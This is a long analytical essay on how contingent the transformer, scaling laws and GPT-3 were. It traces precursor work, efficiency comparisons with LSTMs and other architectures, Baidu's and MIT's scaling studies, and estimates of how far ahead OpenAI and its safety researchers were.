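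Self-attention was attractive mainly for its speed. Recurrent networks, the older kind that read one word at a time, are slow to train. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network during training, must also go word by word, so training time grows with the length of the text no matter how many chips are used. Self-attention avoids this but compares every pair of words, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. That mattered little for translation, where the number of words in a sentence was much smaller than the number of entries in each word's vector.

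Dropping recurrence created two problems. Attention takes a weighted average of information from different words, which blurs it, and one set of weights can express only one kind of relevance, so each layer ran eight smaller attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Together they took about as much computation as one full-sized head. Attention also ignores word order, which would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look the same. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of sine and cosine values, based on each word's position, to that word's vector. Learned position signals worked about equally well.

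A translation model must also write the translation. During training, the correct translation is already available, so the model can learn to predict all of its words at the same time, as long as no prediction uses later words. A mask prevents this by setting the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The finished model had six layers for reading and six for writing, each with a small ordinary network after attention.

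The transformer scored 28.4 on the standard English-to-German test, which measures overlap with human translations, and beat the best earlier systems by more than two points. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. A smaller version trained in 12 hours and also beat every earlier system on that test.

The transformer needed one radical suggestion and a lot of engineering. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position representation. Their coauthors built the first models, tested many variants and rewrote the code.

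### The pieces before June 2017

Jürgen Schmidhuber has the oldest claim to priority. In 1991 he described a network that learned to reprogram a second network by outputting pairs of vectors, whose products became changes to the second network's weights. He called these fast weights. In 2021 he and two colleagues showed that the scheme is mathematically equivalent to self-attention without the softmax. But the 1991 version lacked multiple heads and parallel training, and he tested it on tiny problems. He then worked with Sepp Hochreiter on the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that dominated text processing until the transformer. That later work suggests he was a long way from the transformer in 1991.

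The transformer's direct ancestor is the attention mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published in September 2014. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector. Theirs could use all the source words when producing each new one. It still processed the source and produced the translation with recurrent networks, and the words of a sentence didn't attend to each other. Almost everyone later on the timeline built on this paper, so losing the three researchers would have set all of them back.

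In January 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata, in Edinburgh, let each word attend to earlier words of the same text, but inside an LSTM. Five months later, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) removed the recurrence. Its model judged whether one sentence follows from another by matching up words, such as "cannot sleep" with "awake". An optional step let the words within each sentence attend to each other, with a crude signal for distance that treated all gaps of more than ten words alike. With that step, the model reached 86.8% accuracy using 582,000 parameters, while Cheng's LSTM had reached 86.3% with 3.4 million. But it could only classify pairs of sentences, and it didn't stack attention in layers. Uszkoreit co-wrote the paper, so it is better read as the Google team's own first step toward the transformer,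 a year before the finished design, than as independent work.

In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017), Lin, Feng and colleagues at IBM and in Montreal came close to the transformer's multiple attention heads. They summarised a sentence with several sets of attention weights, and added a penalty to make each set focus on something different. They suspected that carrying meaning along every step of a recurrent network was "relatively hard and not necessary". But they kept an LSTM underneath and applied attention only once, to summarise the sentence rather than relate its words to each other. They were independent of Google's team, and they credit another group with using the same kind of self-attention to answer questions at around the same time.

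Facebook took another route to parallel training, using convolutional networks, which calculate each position from a small window of neighbours and so can process all positions at once. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used one to read the source sentence and found position signals essential, but kept a recurrent network to write the translation. In May 2017, five weeks before the transformer, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues) made the whole model convolutional. The model had position signals, and every layer of the half that wrote the translation had its own attention to the source sentence. It beat Google's LSTM system on two translation tests and produced translations about ten times as fast.

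The Facebook model lacked self-attention. Six layers with windows of five words cover only 25 words, so using information from further away takes more layers. Gehring and colleagues worked independently of the transformer team. "Attention Is All You Need" cites their paper when it discusses position signals.

| Work | Words attend within one text | Parallel training | Several attention patterns | Word-order signal | Writes text | Independent of the transformer team |
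|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, 1991 | In effect | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bahdanau's attention, 2014 | No | No | No | From recurrence | Yes | Yes |
| Cheng's LSTM, January 2016 | Yes | No | No | From recurrence | Yes | Yes |
| Parikh and colleagues, June 2016 | Optional | Yes | No | Crude | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues, March 2017 | Partly | No | Yes | From recurrence | No | Yes |
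| Gehring and colleagues, May 2017 | No | Yes | One per writing layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

By May 2017, people outside Google had published work on each part of the transformer, but none of them had combined the parts. Several groups were explicitly trying to replace recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues name three convolutional designs with that goal, including ByteNet from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Most of these groups seem to have regarded convolution as the obvious replacement.

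### Why the later papers don't count as rediscoveries

Several similar designs appeared in the six months after the transformer. The strongest candidate for a near miss was *DiSAN* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), published in September by researchers in Sydney and Seattle. It described a network that classified sentences using self-attention alone, with no recurrence or convolution. The network handled word order with two masks, one allowing attention only forwards and the other only backwards, and it set a record on a standard test of inference between sentences. However, it had no stack of layers and couldn't write text. It also calculated a whole vector of scores for each pair of words instead of a single number, which would have taken a lot of computing resources on long texts.

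Shen and colleagues discuss the transformer as "very recent work", so their paper can't show what they would have done without it. Their design differs enough from the transformer in parts that they may have started work before it was published. If so, the field was perhaps months from an attention-only network, though not necessarily from one that could generate language.

The other papers are less informative. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (July 2017) alternated convolutions with attention in a model meant to learn new tasks from a few examples, and took its style of attention from Vaswani and colleagues. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) let each point in a network, such as a paper in a citation database, attend to its neighbours. The model had self-attention and several heads but wasn't designed for sequences. *Representation Learning for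 Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares the model's heads to those of an earlier translation paper.

*Non-local Neural Networks* (November 2017) is more interesting because it reached attention between all pairs of positions by a separate route, from image processing. It calculates each part of an image or video as a weighted average over all the other parts, following an older image-processing method called non-local means. The same formula covers self-attention as a special case. But *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) reports that *Non-local Neural Networks* itself related the work to self-attention in translation, so the team knew of that result by the time they published. They also used the operation as an addition to convolutional networks and had no reason to build a language model from it.

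The timeline contains no clearly independent rediscovery of the transformer after "Attention Is All You Need" appeared in June 2017. One was hardly possible, because the paper and its code were public and anyone working on the same idea would have read the paper within weeks. Lead time therefore has to be estimated from how close others were beforehand.

### Pretraining on raw text

The record is clearer for pretraining. In November 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, at Google, trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage, and then used the trained network as the starting point for a text classifier. This was recognisably the modern method on a small scale, though it worked best with a lot of unlabelled text similar to the text being classified. Few people followed it up in the next two years.

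Then several groups did so within about a year. In early 2017 OpenAI trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its internal units tracked whether a review was positive. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, an LSTM pretrained on Wikipedia and then adjusted to each task. Four weeks later researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published ELMo, which fed the internal states of pretrained LSTMs into other models. Neither ULMFiT nor ELMo used a transformer. The two groups used different methods and seem to have worked independently, though both knew of Dai and Le's work.

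GPT-1, released in June 2018, combined next-word pretraining with a transformer. The GPT-1 paper cites Dai and Le and ULMFiT as the closest earlier work. Its version of the transformer, which keeps only the decoder (the half that generates text), came from a Google paper that January on summarising Wikipedia's sources. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered GPT-1's average score across the tasks tested by 5.6 points, so pretraining would have worked without the transformer, but less well.

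Google published BERT four months after GPT-1. BERT learned by filling in missing words, which made it better at analysing text but unable to write fluently. The BERT team knew about GPT-1 and made one version the same size for comparison, so their work wasn't fully independent. But Google already had the transformer, and the team had ELMo's results to beat, so they would probably have tried pretraining a transformer anyway. A fair guess is that without GPT-1, a pretrained transformer would have arrived about four months later, with a range of one month to a year. The upper end applies to models that generate text, because BERT's success drew many researchers away from them.

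### How much better was the transformer?

The effect of a delay depends partly on how good the alternatives were. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with one alternative, the LSTM, by training both at many sizes on the same web text, with the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into pieces). The figures here are from the paper's 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

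Their measure is compute-equivalent gain. If an LSTM needs ten times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same prediction error, the transformer's gain is ten. At an error of 5.3, the gain was 7.9. That error is a very easy target, since a model that reaches it gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 0.5% on average. At a stricter threshold, the gain rose to 29. When extrapolated to the compute budgets of frontier models, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers was 352.

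The gain grows because the two error curves have different slopes. After subtracting an irreducible error of 1.9, which no model can remove, Gundlach and colleagues fitted

transformer: remaining error = 86.2 × compute^−0.093

LSTM: remaining error = 39.7 × compute^−0.067

Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's gain is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. The gain therefore grows by a factor of about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in that compute.

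Most of these gains come from the 2017 design. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reversing four later improvements, and found that the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. At the easy threshold, the original style of transformer would therefore have been about six times as efficient as an LSTM (7.9 / 1.33). Its slope, 0.089, was almost as steep as the modern version's.

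The large extrapolated number is much less reliable than the small ones. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a quarter of GPT-1's 117 million and about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 from all the innovations they studied up to 2023, but varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way gave estimates from 485 to 35,860. That test held the error fixed at a point within the measured range. Without that constraint, the estimates ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first version of the paper put the transformer's share at 846 in a comparable extrapolation, more than twice the revised figure.

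The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and that nobody made a similar effort for LSTMs. Their LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 pieces of text. However, they tuned learning rates separately for each design, found that one layer worked better than two, and removed dropout, a technique against overfitting, which cut one model's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. They cite a study of speech models that found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between pure transformers and hybrids with LSTM parts.

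But two features of the experiment tend to understate the transformer's advantage. The texts were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer's ability to connect distant words hardly mattered. The gain was also measured in arithmetic operations rather than time. An LSTM has to do many of its operations in sequence, which leaves a graphics chip partly idle, so its practical disadvantage was larger than the ratio suggests.

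The original translation results provide a check at a larger scale. Google's best LSTM system, an ensemble of several models, scored 26.3 on English to German with about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, by Vaswani and colleagues' estimate. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 55 times fewer. Ensembles use compute inefficiently, so this ratio overstates the transformer's advantage, but it suggests that the transformer was already tens of times more efficient in 2017.

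In an opinion post for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, one writer accepts that the result lends real support to the idea that gains grow with compute. But the writer is wary of relying too heavily on one paper, and describes its first version as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The writer also thinks better training data explains much of the progress attributed to algorithms. This is a good objection to the paper's account of overall progress, but it matters less for the comparison between LSTMs and transformers, because both trained on the same data.

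*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, concludes that the transformer was the only large improvement to the core learning method, apart from a later correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. The author estimates that everything else since 2018 adds up to perhaps a factor of ten, but disclaims expertise and calls this a rough impression. If the essay is right, contingency matters unusually much for the transformer, because losing a single improvement worth a factor of dozens would slow progress far more than losing one of hundreds of small ones.

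There is some dispute about whether the transformer stands so far above the other advances. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times at large scale, and in both the gain kept growing with compute.

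### What a delay would have cost

One way to express these gains is as years of growth in computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year. If that growth had continued without the transformer, the time needed to make up for its absence would be

years = ln(gain) / ln(4.2)

A gain of 7.9 corresponds to 1.4 years, 29 to 2.3 years, and 352 to 4.1 years. But these figures assume that nobody would ever have found the transformer or anything like it. Even then, they may be too low, since investors might have funded less growth if the results had been worse.

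Discovering the transformer a year late would have delayed later systems by about a year at most, however large its advantage. Whoever found it in 2019 would have had that full advantage immediately, at whatever scale they could then afford, because the gain doesn't accumulate over years of use. Work that depended on the transformer, including GPT-1 and the software for running such models on thousands of chips, would have started late, but even that could have gone faster with better hardware.

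An advance also becomes harder to miss as its gains grow. In 2017 a badly tuned transformer might have looked no better than a well-tuned LSTM, because poor tuning could easily cancel a sevenfold advantage on small models. Forethought argues that by 2026 even an awful implementation would clearly beat an LSTM, since it might be 100 times as efficient instead of 1,000. The chance of rediscovery each year would therefore have risen, which makes very long delays less likely than a constant chance implies. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the fitted curves imply that the penalty for still using LSTMs would have grown by about half each year.

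The idea helps only if someone tries it on a big enough model. A well-equipped university group could have afforded to do so, since the smaller transformer took 12 hours to train on eight chips.

### Could another design have served?

Convolutional networks were the nearest substitute for the transformer in 2017. They trained in parallel, worked on large datasets and had Facebook's backing. On English-to-German translation, an ensemble of Gehring and colleagues' models scored 26.4 using 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, 23 times what the smaller transformer used for its better score. On English to French, one of their single models beat the smaller transformer by 40.5 to 38.1. The larger transformer reached 41.8 with less than a sixth of that single model's compute. Convolutional networks would have been good enough for early pretraining experiments, but building GPT-3 with them would have been expensive.

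Researchers working on convolutional models also kept adding attention to them. *CNN Is All You Need* (December 2017) describes an improved convolutional translator that, despite its title, uses self-attention in both halves. That work could draw on the transformer, which had already been published. But before the transformer appeared, Gehring and colleagues had put attention in every layer that produced the translation, and letting the words of a sentence attend to each other would have been a natural next experiment. Researchers could then easily have asked what the convolutions were still contributing. Work on convolutional models was therefore both an alternative to the transformer and a likely way of finding it.

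Recurrent networks were more competitive than their reputation suggests. In April 2018 Google researchers added multiple attention heads and newer training methods to a recurrent translator, and it beat the transformer on both tests used in the original transformer paper. Some of the transformer's lead in 2017 evidently came from better training rather than its architecture. But the improved network still had to process words in order, which becomes a bigger problem as models and texts grow. ULMFiT and ELMo show that the pretraining boom would have begun on LSTMs even without the transformer.

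State-space models are the best modern alternative to the transformer. Like recurrent networks, they keep a running summary of the sequence, but they update it by a rule simple enough that training can process the whole sequence in parallel. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, matched transformers of up to about three billion parameters. The mathematics for running simple recurrences in parallel was known by 2017, so more researchers might have pursued this approach had the transformer not existed. But Mamba drew on six more years of research and on carefully written code for newer chips, so a version good enough to replace the transformer before 2020 seems unlikely.

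### How long would the field have waited?

At the start of 2017, at least four other groups were close to the transformer's design: Facebook's translation team, the ByteNet researchers at DeepMind, the group at IBM and in Montreal, and perhaps the one in Sydney. If the transformer's eight authors had turned to other problems then, each of these groups might have had a 20 to 40% chance per year of trying attention without recurrence or convolution and getting it to work. The chance that at least one succeeded within a year would be between 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) and 87% (1 − 0.6⁴), and the average wait would be between 13 and 6 months. The individual chances are guesses, but they fit a field in which several well-funded teams had the same goal and had published most of the parts.

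This may be too optimistic, because the parts look easier to assemble now than they did then. Uszkoreit had a model without recurrence in June 2016, and he and seven colleagues, with Google's resources, still needed another year to reach the transformer. The idea was public, but nobody else took it up in that time. The design also needed details that a rival could easily have got wrong, such as raising the learning rate slowly at the start of training, so a competent team might have tried it, seen poor results and gone back to convolutions.

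Without its eight authors, the transformer or a working substitute would probably have arrived about a year later, with an 80% range of four months to two and a half years. The delay could have been as short as four months if Facebook's team had tried self-attention as its next project, or as long as two and a half years if convolutions and improved LSTMs had kept everyone busy until models grew large enough to make the weaknesses of those methods obvious. Removing all of Google would also take away DeepMind, BERT and the improved recurrent translator, and might raise the central estimate to eighteen months.

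## Scaling laws and the decision to build GPT-3

GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2. Both were transformers that OpenAI had pretrained on text from the web, but GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Building it took very little new theory, but it required a reason to expect that a much larger model would be much better, and someone willing to spend millions of dollars on that expectation. By 2019, scaling laws had given many researchers the reason, but hardly any had acted on it. The scaling laws and the willingness to spend money on them therefore need separate lead times.

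### The formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. Their measure was the loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the text. When a model had plenty of data and trained for long enough, the loss followed a power law:

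L = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that store the vocabulary and word positions), and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

For a model of GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076, or 2.30. For GPT-3's 175 billion, it gives 1.60. This means the larger model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 20% (e^−1.60), up from about 10% (e^−2.30) for the smaller one. The formula is only a rough guide to GPT-3, because OpenAI stopped training it well before its loss had levelled off.

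Loss also followed a power law in the amount of training text, similar to the one for compute described earlier, with an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so anyone with a fixed compute budget also has to choose between training a big model briefly and training a small one for a long time. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Model size should grow faster because a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss with less text and fewer updates. This holds even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, doubling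 the text lowers the loss by more than doubling the model does. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer who trained a model 2.7 times larger and stopped early would need 65% less compute than one who trained, as was usual, almost until the loss stopped falling.

This was an argument for building giant models, but a lower loss is only useful if it makes a model better at things people care about, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether it would. They also knew that the laws had to fail somewhere. Their equations began to contradict each other at a little under 10²⁴ operations, though they thought that figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used about a third of that amount, so OpenAI was spending its money close to where the laws might fail, in the hope of abilities that the laws didn't predict.

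### Earlier versions of the formula

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at Bell Labs wanted to know which programs for reading handwritten digits were worth a long training run. They trained each program on small samples, fitted its test error to a constant plus a power of the sample size, and used the curve to predict its error on the full dataset. OpenAI later used scaling laws the same way, running small experiments to predict the results of expensive ones.

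Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, did something similar for language in 2001. They trained several simple methods to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The error was still falling at a billion words of training text, the most they tried. They concluded that researchers might do better to collect more text than to keep refining methods on small collections.

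The work closest to OpenAI's came from the Chinese company Baidu in December 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error fell with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of graphics-chip time. They trained each type of model on portions of a dataset that roughly doubled in size at each step, and searched for the best model size each time. Error followed a power law in all four fields. For models that predicted the next word, the exponent was about 0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by about 4.5%. Two different types of recurrent network had almost the same exponent. Better designs lowered error at every data size but did not make it fall faster as data grew, which suggested that a company could rely on scale even without clever new ideas.

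Hestness and colleagues recommended scale as a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs, and thought companies could use the curves to decide whether to buy more data or computing power. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), calculated that bringing a word-predicting model close to the estimated limit for English would take 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. One pass through the data would take about a week on 2,048 chips. At around $3 an hour per chip, the list price for renting a comparable one, that comes to roughly a million dollars.

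Baidu could easily have afforded this. By the rule of six operations per parameter per word, one pass would have taken around a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute. But the three researchers, who were still planning around recurrent networks rather than transformers, treated the result as a problem for hardware designers. Although they had a usable formula and a cost estimate, they recommended chips with more memory and didn't propose building the model, and Baidu didn't build it.

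Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into one equation. The group, mainly at MIT, published it in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. Leaving out a correction for very small models, the equation was

error = a / data^α + b / parameters^β + c

where c is the error that no amount of scale can remove. To test it, they fitted the equation to models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, and predicted the error of the full-sized versions to within about 5%. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, less than GPT-1. Going from there to GPT-3 would have meant extrapolating more than 4,000-fold.

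Kaplan and colleagues added results that would have helped someone decide whether to build GPT-3. They studied transformers instead of recurrent networks, went up to 1.5 billion parameters, and showed that the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude. They also gave a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. According to a footnote in their paper, the equation from Rosenfeld's group appeared after OpenAI's work was complete. If so, OpenAI had its results by about September 2019, and the two groups reached formulas combining model size and data within months of each other.

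OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong. In March 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. DeepMind blamed the difference mainly on OpenAI's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. To test its own rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute. DeepMind's fitted equation had the same form as the one from Rosenfeld's group. In his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimates that the corrected rule would have produced a model as good as GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

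### Amodei's work at Baidu

Dario Amodei oversaw the scaling work at OpenAI and had earlier worked at Baidu, so the two companies' results might not be independent. He was the first-listed author of *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which described Baidu's speech recogniser and included a small table showing how its errors fell with more training data. The recogniser got 29.2% of words wrong on ordinary test speech after training on 120 hours of recordings, 13.8% after 1,200 hours and 8.5% after 12,000 hours.

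Hestness and colleagues cited this result as an earlier example of a power law, and they retrained the same recogniser and used its recordings in their own experiments. Gregory Diamos coauthored all three Baidu papers. Kaplan and colleagues named the 2017 Baidu paper as perhaps one of the two closest to their own. The two groups were therefore not independent by the usual tests, and OpenAI's scaling laws are better described as a continuation of Baidu's than as a rediscovery.

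But we can learn little from this about whether anyone needed Amodei. Hestness and colleagues did their work about two years after he left Baidu, and Banko and Brill had published a similar curve 14 years before the speech paper. Rosenfeld and colleagues list three more groups that, from 2015 to 2018, found power laws between error and the amount of data. Rosenfeld's group also knew of Baidu's 2017 paper, so they depended partly on Baidu, but their paper shares no authors with OpenAI's, and they reached their equation without seeing OpenAI's. The Baidu work also doesn't count as safety-motivated, since its purpose was better speech recognition.

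OpenAI's paper therefore brought the formula forward by only a short time. Without the paper, the field would still have had the equation from Rosenfeld's group, and someone would have needed to check it on larger transformers. Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft were all training such models by then. A reasonable estimate of the speedup is four months, with a range from zero to a year.

### Why OpenAI's safety researchers wanted larger models

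In December 2024, Anthropic released a conversation between its cofounders in which Amodei said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. A model has to understand an instruction before human feedback can teach it to follow the instruction well. Another cofounder added that the scaling work took place in the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would make other people take the team and safety seriously. Amodei agreed.

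Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, and two more are thanked in its acknowledgements. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* traces the idea to the mid-2010s, when some of the founders noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter, and says they made it precise in 2019.

These are recollections from people whose company depends on its reputation for safety, so evidence from the time matters more. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences, which is enough to count him as a safety-motivated researcher. The evidence that safety motivated his coauthors is weaker. When they discussed their results in the paper, they compared the laws to those of an ideal gas and called for more work on training models across many chips, but didn't mention safety.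 When asked in the 2024 conversation why he works on AI, Jared Kaplan said he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. He may have been joking, but the only evidence for the forecasting motive is still later testimony.

OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to build GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single model, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. He argued that OpenAI should get well ahead and then withhold the model while it worked on the dangers. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. But Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Without the safety researchers, these three and Alec Radford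 would probably still have built larger models, though perhaps not one a hundred times the size of GPT-2 in a single jump.

Paul Christiano thinks safety research in general has sped up AI very little, but he makes an exception for GPT-3. He argues that the field persistently overvalued clever ideas relative to spending money on larger models. To the extent that people worried about safety accelerated AI, he thinks they did it by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have. On this view, they contributed the decision to scale up, and the right way to estimate how far ahead they were is to ask who else was close to making the same decision.

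### The other large models

| Made public | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 |
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 (sparse) |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1,600 (sparse) |
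| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | 137 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 |
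| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 |

The sparse models are mixtures of experts, so their parameter counts make them look much more expensive than they were.

Other companies were already scaling up before GPT-3. The largest ordinary language model grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion a year later, an elevenfold increase. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around the end of January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. That date is probably a little too early, because NVIDIA based Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2, so part of the growth was a response to OpenAI, and because training costs rise faster than parameter counts when developers also use more text.

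The most surprising entry is Meena, a Google chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters. Google trained it for so long that it used an estimated 1.1 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of GPT-3's total. By Cottier's estimate of the savings from DeepMind's rule, that was about enough compute to train a model as good as GPT-3. Google had used it by January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, but on a small model trained on online conversations. People at Google had also considered much larger models. Baidu's researchers noted in 2019 that Google had talked of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

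Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that computing for the whole project cost about $49 million. Google and DeepMind could afford this and already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier concludes that they lacked insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. For smaller organisations, he thinks the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by access to skilled engineers.

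The release dates of other models of GPT-3's size don't show how soon a rival would have appeared if GPT-3 had not been built. Nearly all of these models became public at least a year after GPT-3, which looks like strong evidence that nobody else was about to build one, but several of their developers were reacting to GPT-3, and others kept their models secret for months. DeepMind, for example, finished training Gopher in December 2020 and published it a year later.

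Hao concludes that other companies didn't commit to scaling until ChatGPT came out. This is true of the largest investments, but it understates what Google was already doing. PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3, and Google published it seven months before ChatGPT. Huawei, Inspur and Baidu also built models with more parameters than GPT-3 within 19 months of its release. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have got a billion dollars for such a project without first knowing what it would be good for. That is compatible with the Chinese models, because GPT-3 had already shown those teams the uses of a large model.

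### How independent was DeepMind?

DeepMind finished Gopher, the first model better than GPT-3, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so it may seem that DeepMind was already about to build a model like GPT-3.

But DeepMind's effort also came partly from the safety community. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, to use them for communication and for alignment schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Hao reports that Irving had brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger language models. Irving's account somewhat supports the view that DeepMind would have gone ahead anyway, since the work began before GPT-3 was public, though he also said that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push".

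Irving's role matters a great deal for judging safety researchers as a group. Without Amodei's team, DeepMind might have built the first model of this kind, for reasons much like Amodei's. But DeepMind might also have started later if nobody in AI had been worried about safety. The nearest rivals would then have been Google's main research group, the Microsoft-NVIDIA partnership, and whoever remained at OpenAI.

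Seven months also understates the gap between the two models. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put Gopher 14 months behind. He estimates that OpenAI could have published the paper about four months earlier than it did. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed publication partly because of concerns about advanced AI, and that the wait was nerve-racking because a rival could have published first. OpenAI may have overestimated how close its rivals were, as people in competitive fields such as structural biology often do.

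### Cottier's two estimates

Cottier has made the most serious attempt to put numbers on GPT-3's lead. He estimates that GPT-3 came out 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just beforehand, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three others:

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the average notable AI system would use as much training compute as GPT-3 | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
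| When the average would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's guess at how far GPT-3 moved other laboratories forward | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

He gave the first method a low weight because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive systems of its time, and comparing it with the average exaggerates how surprising it was. The second method allows for this. Systems that use ten times as much compute as the trend are fairly common, so he estimated when GPT-3's compute would have been only ten times the trend. The third figure comes from an offhand remark by someone who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 10.9 months.

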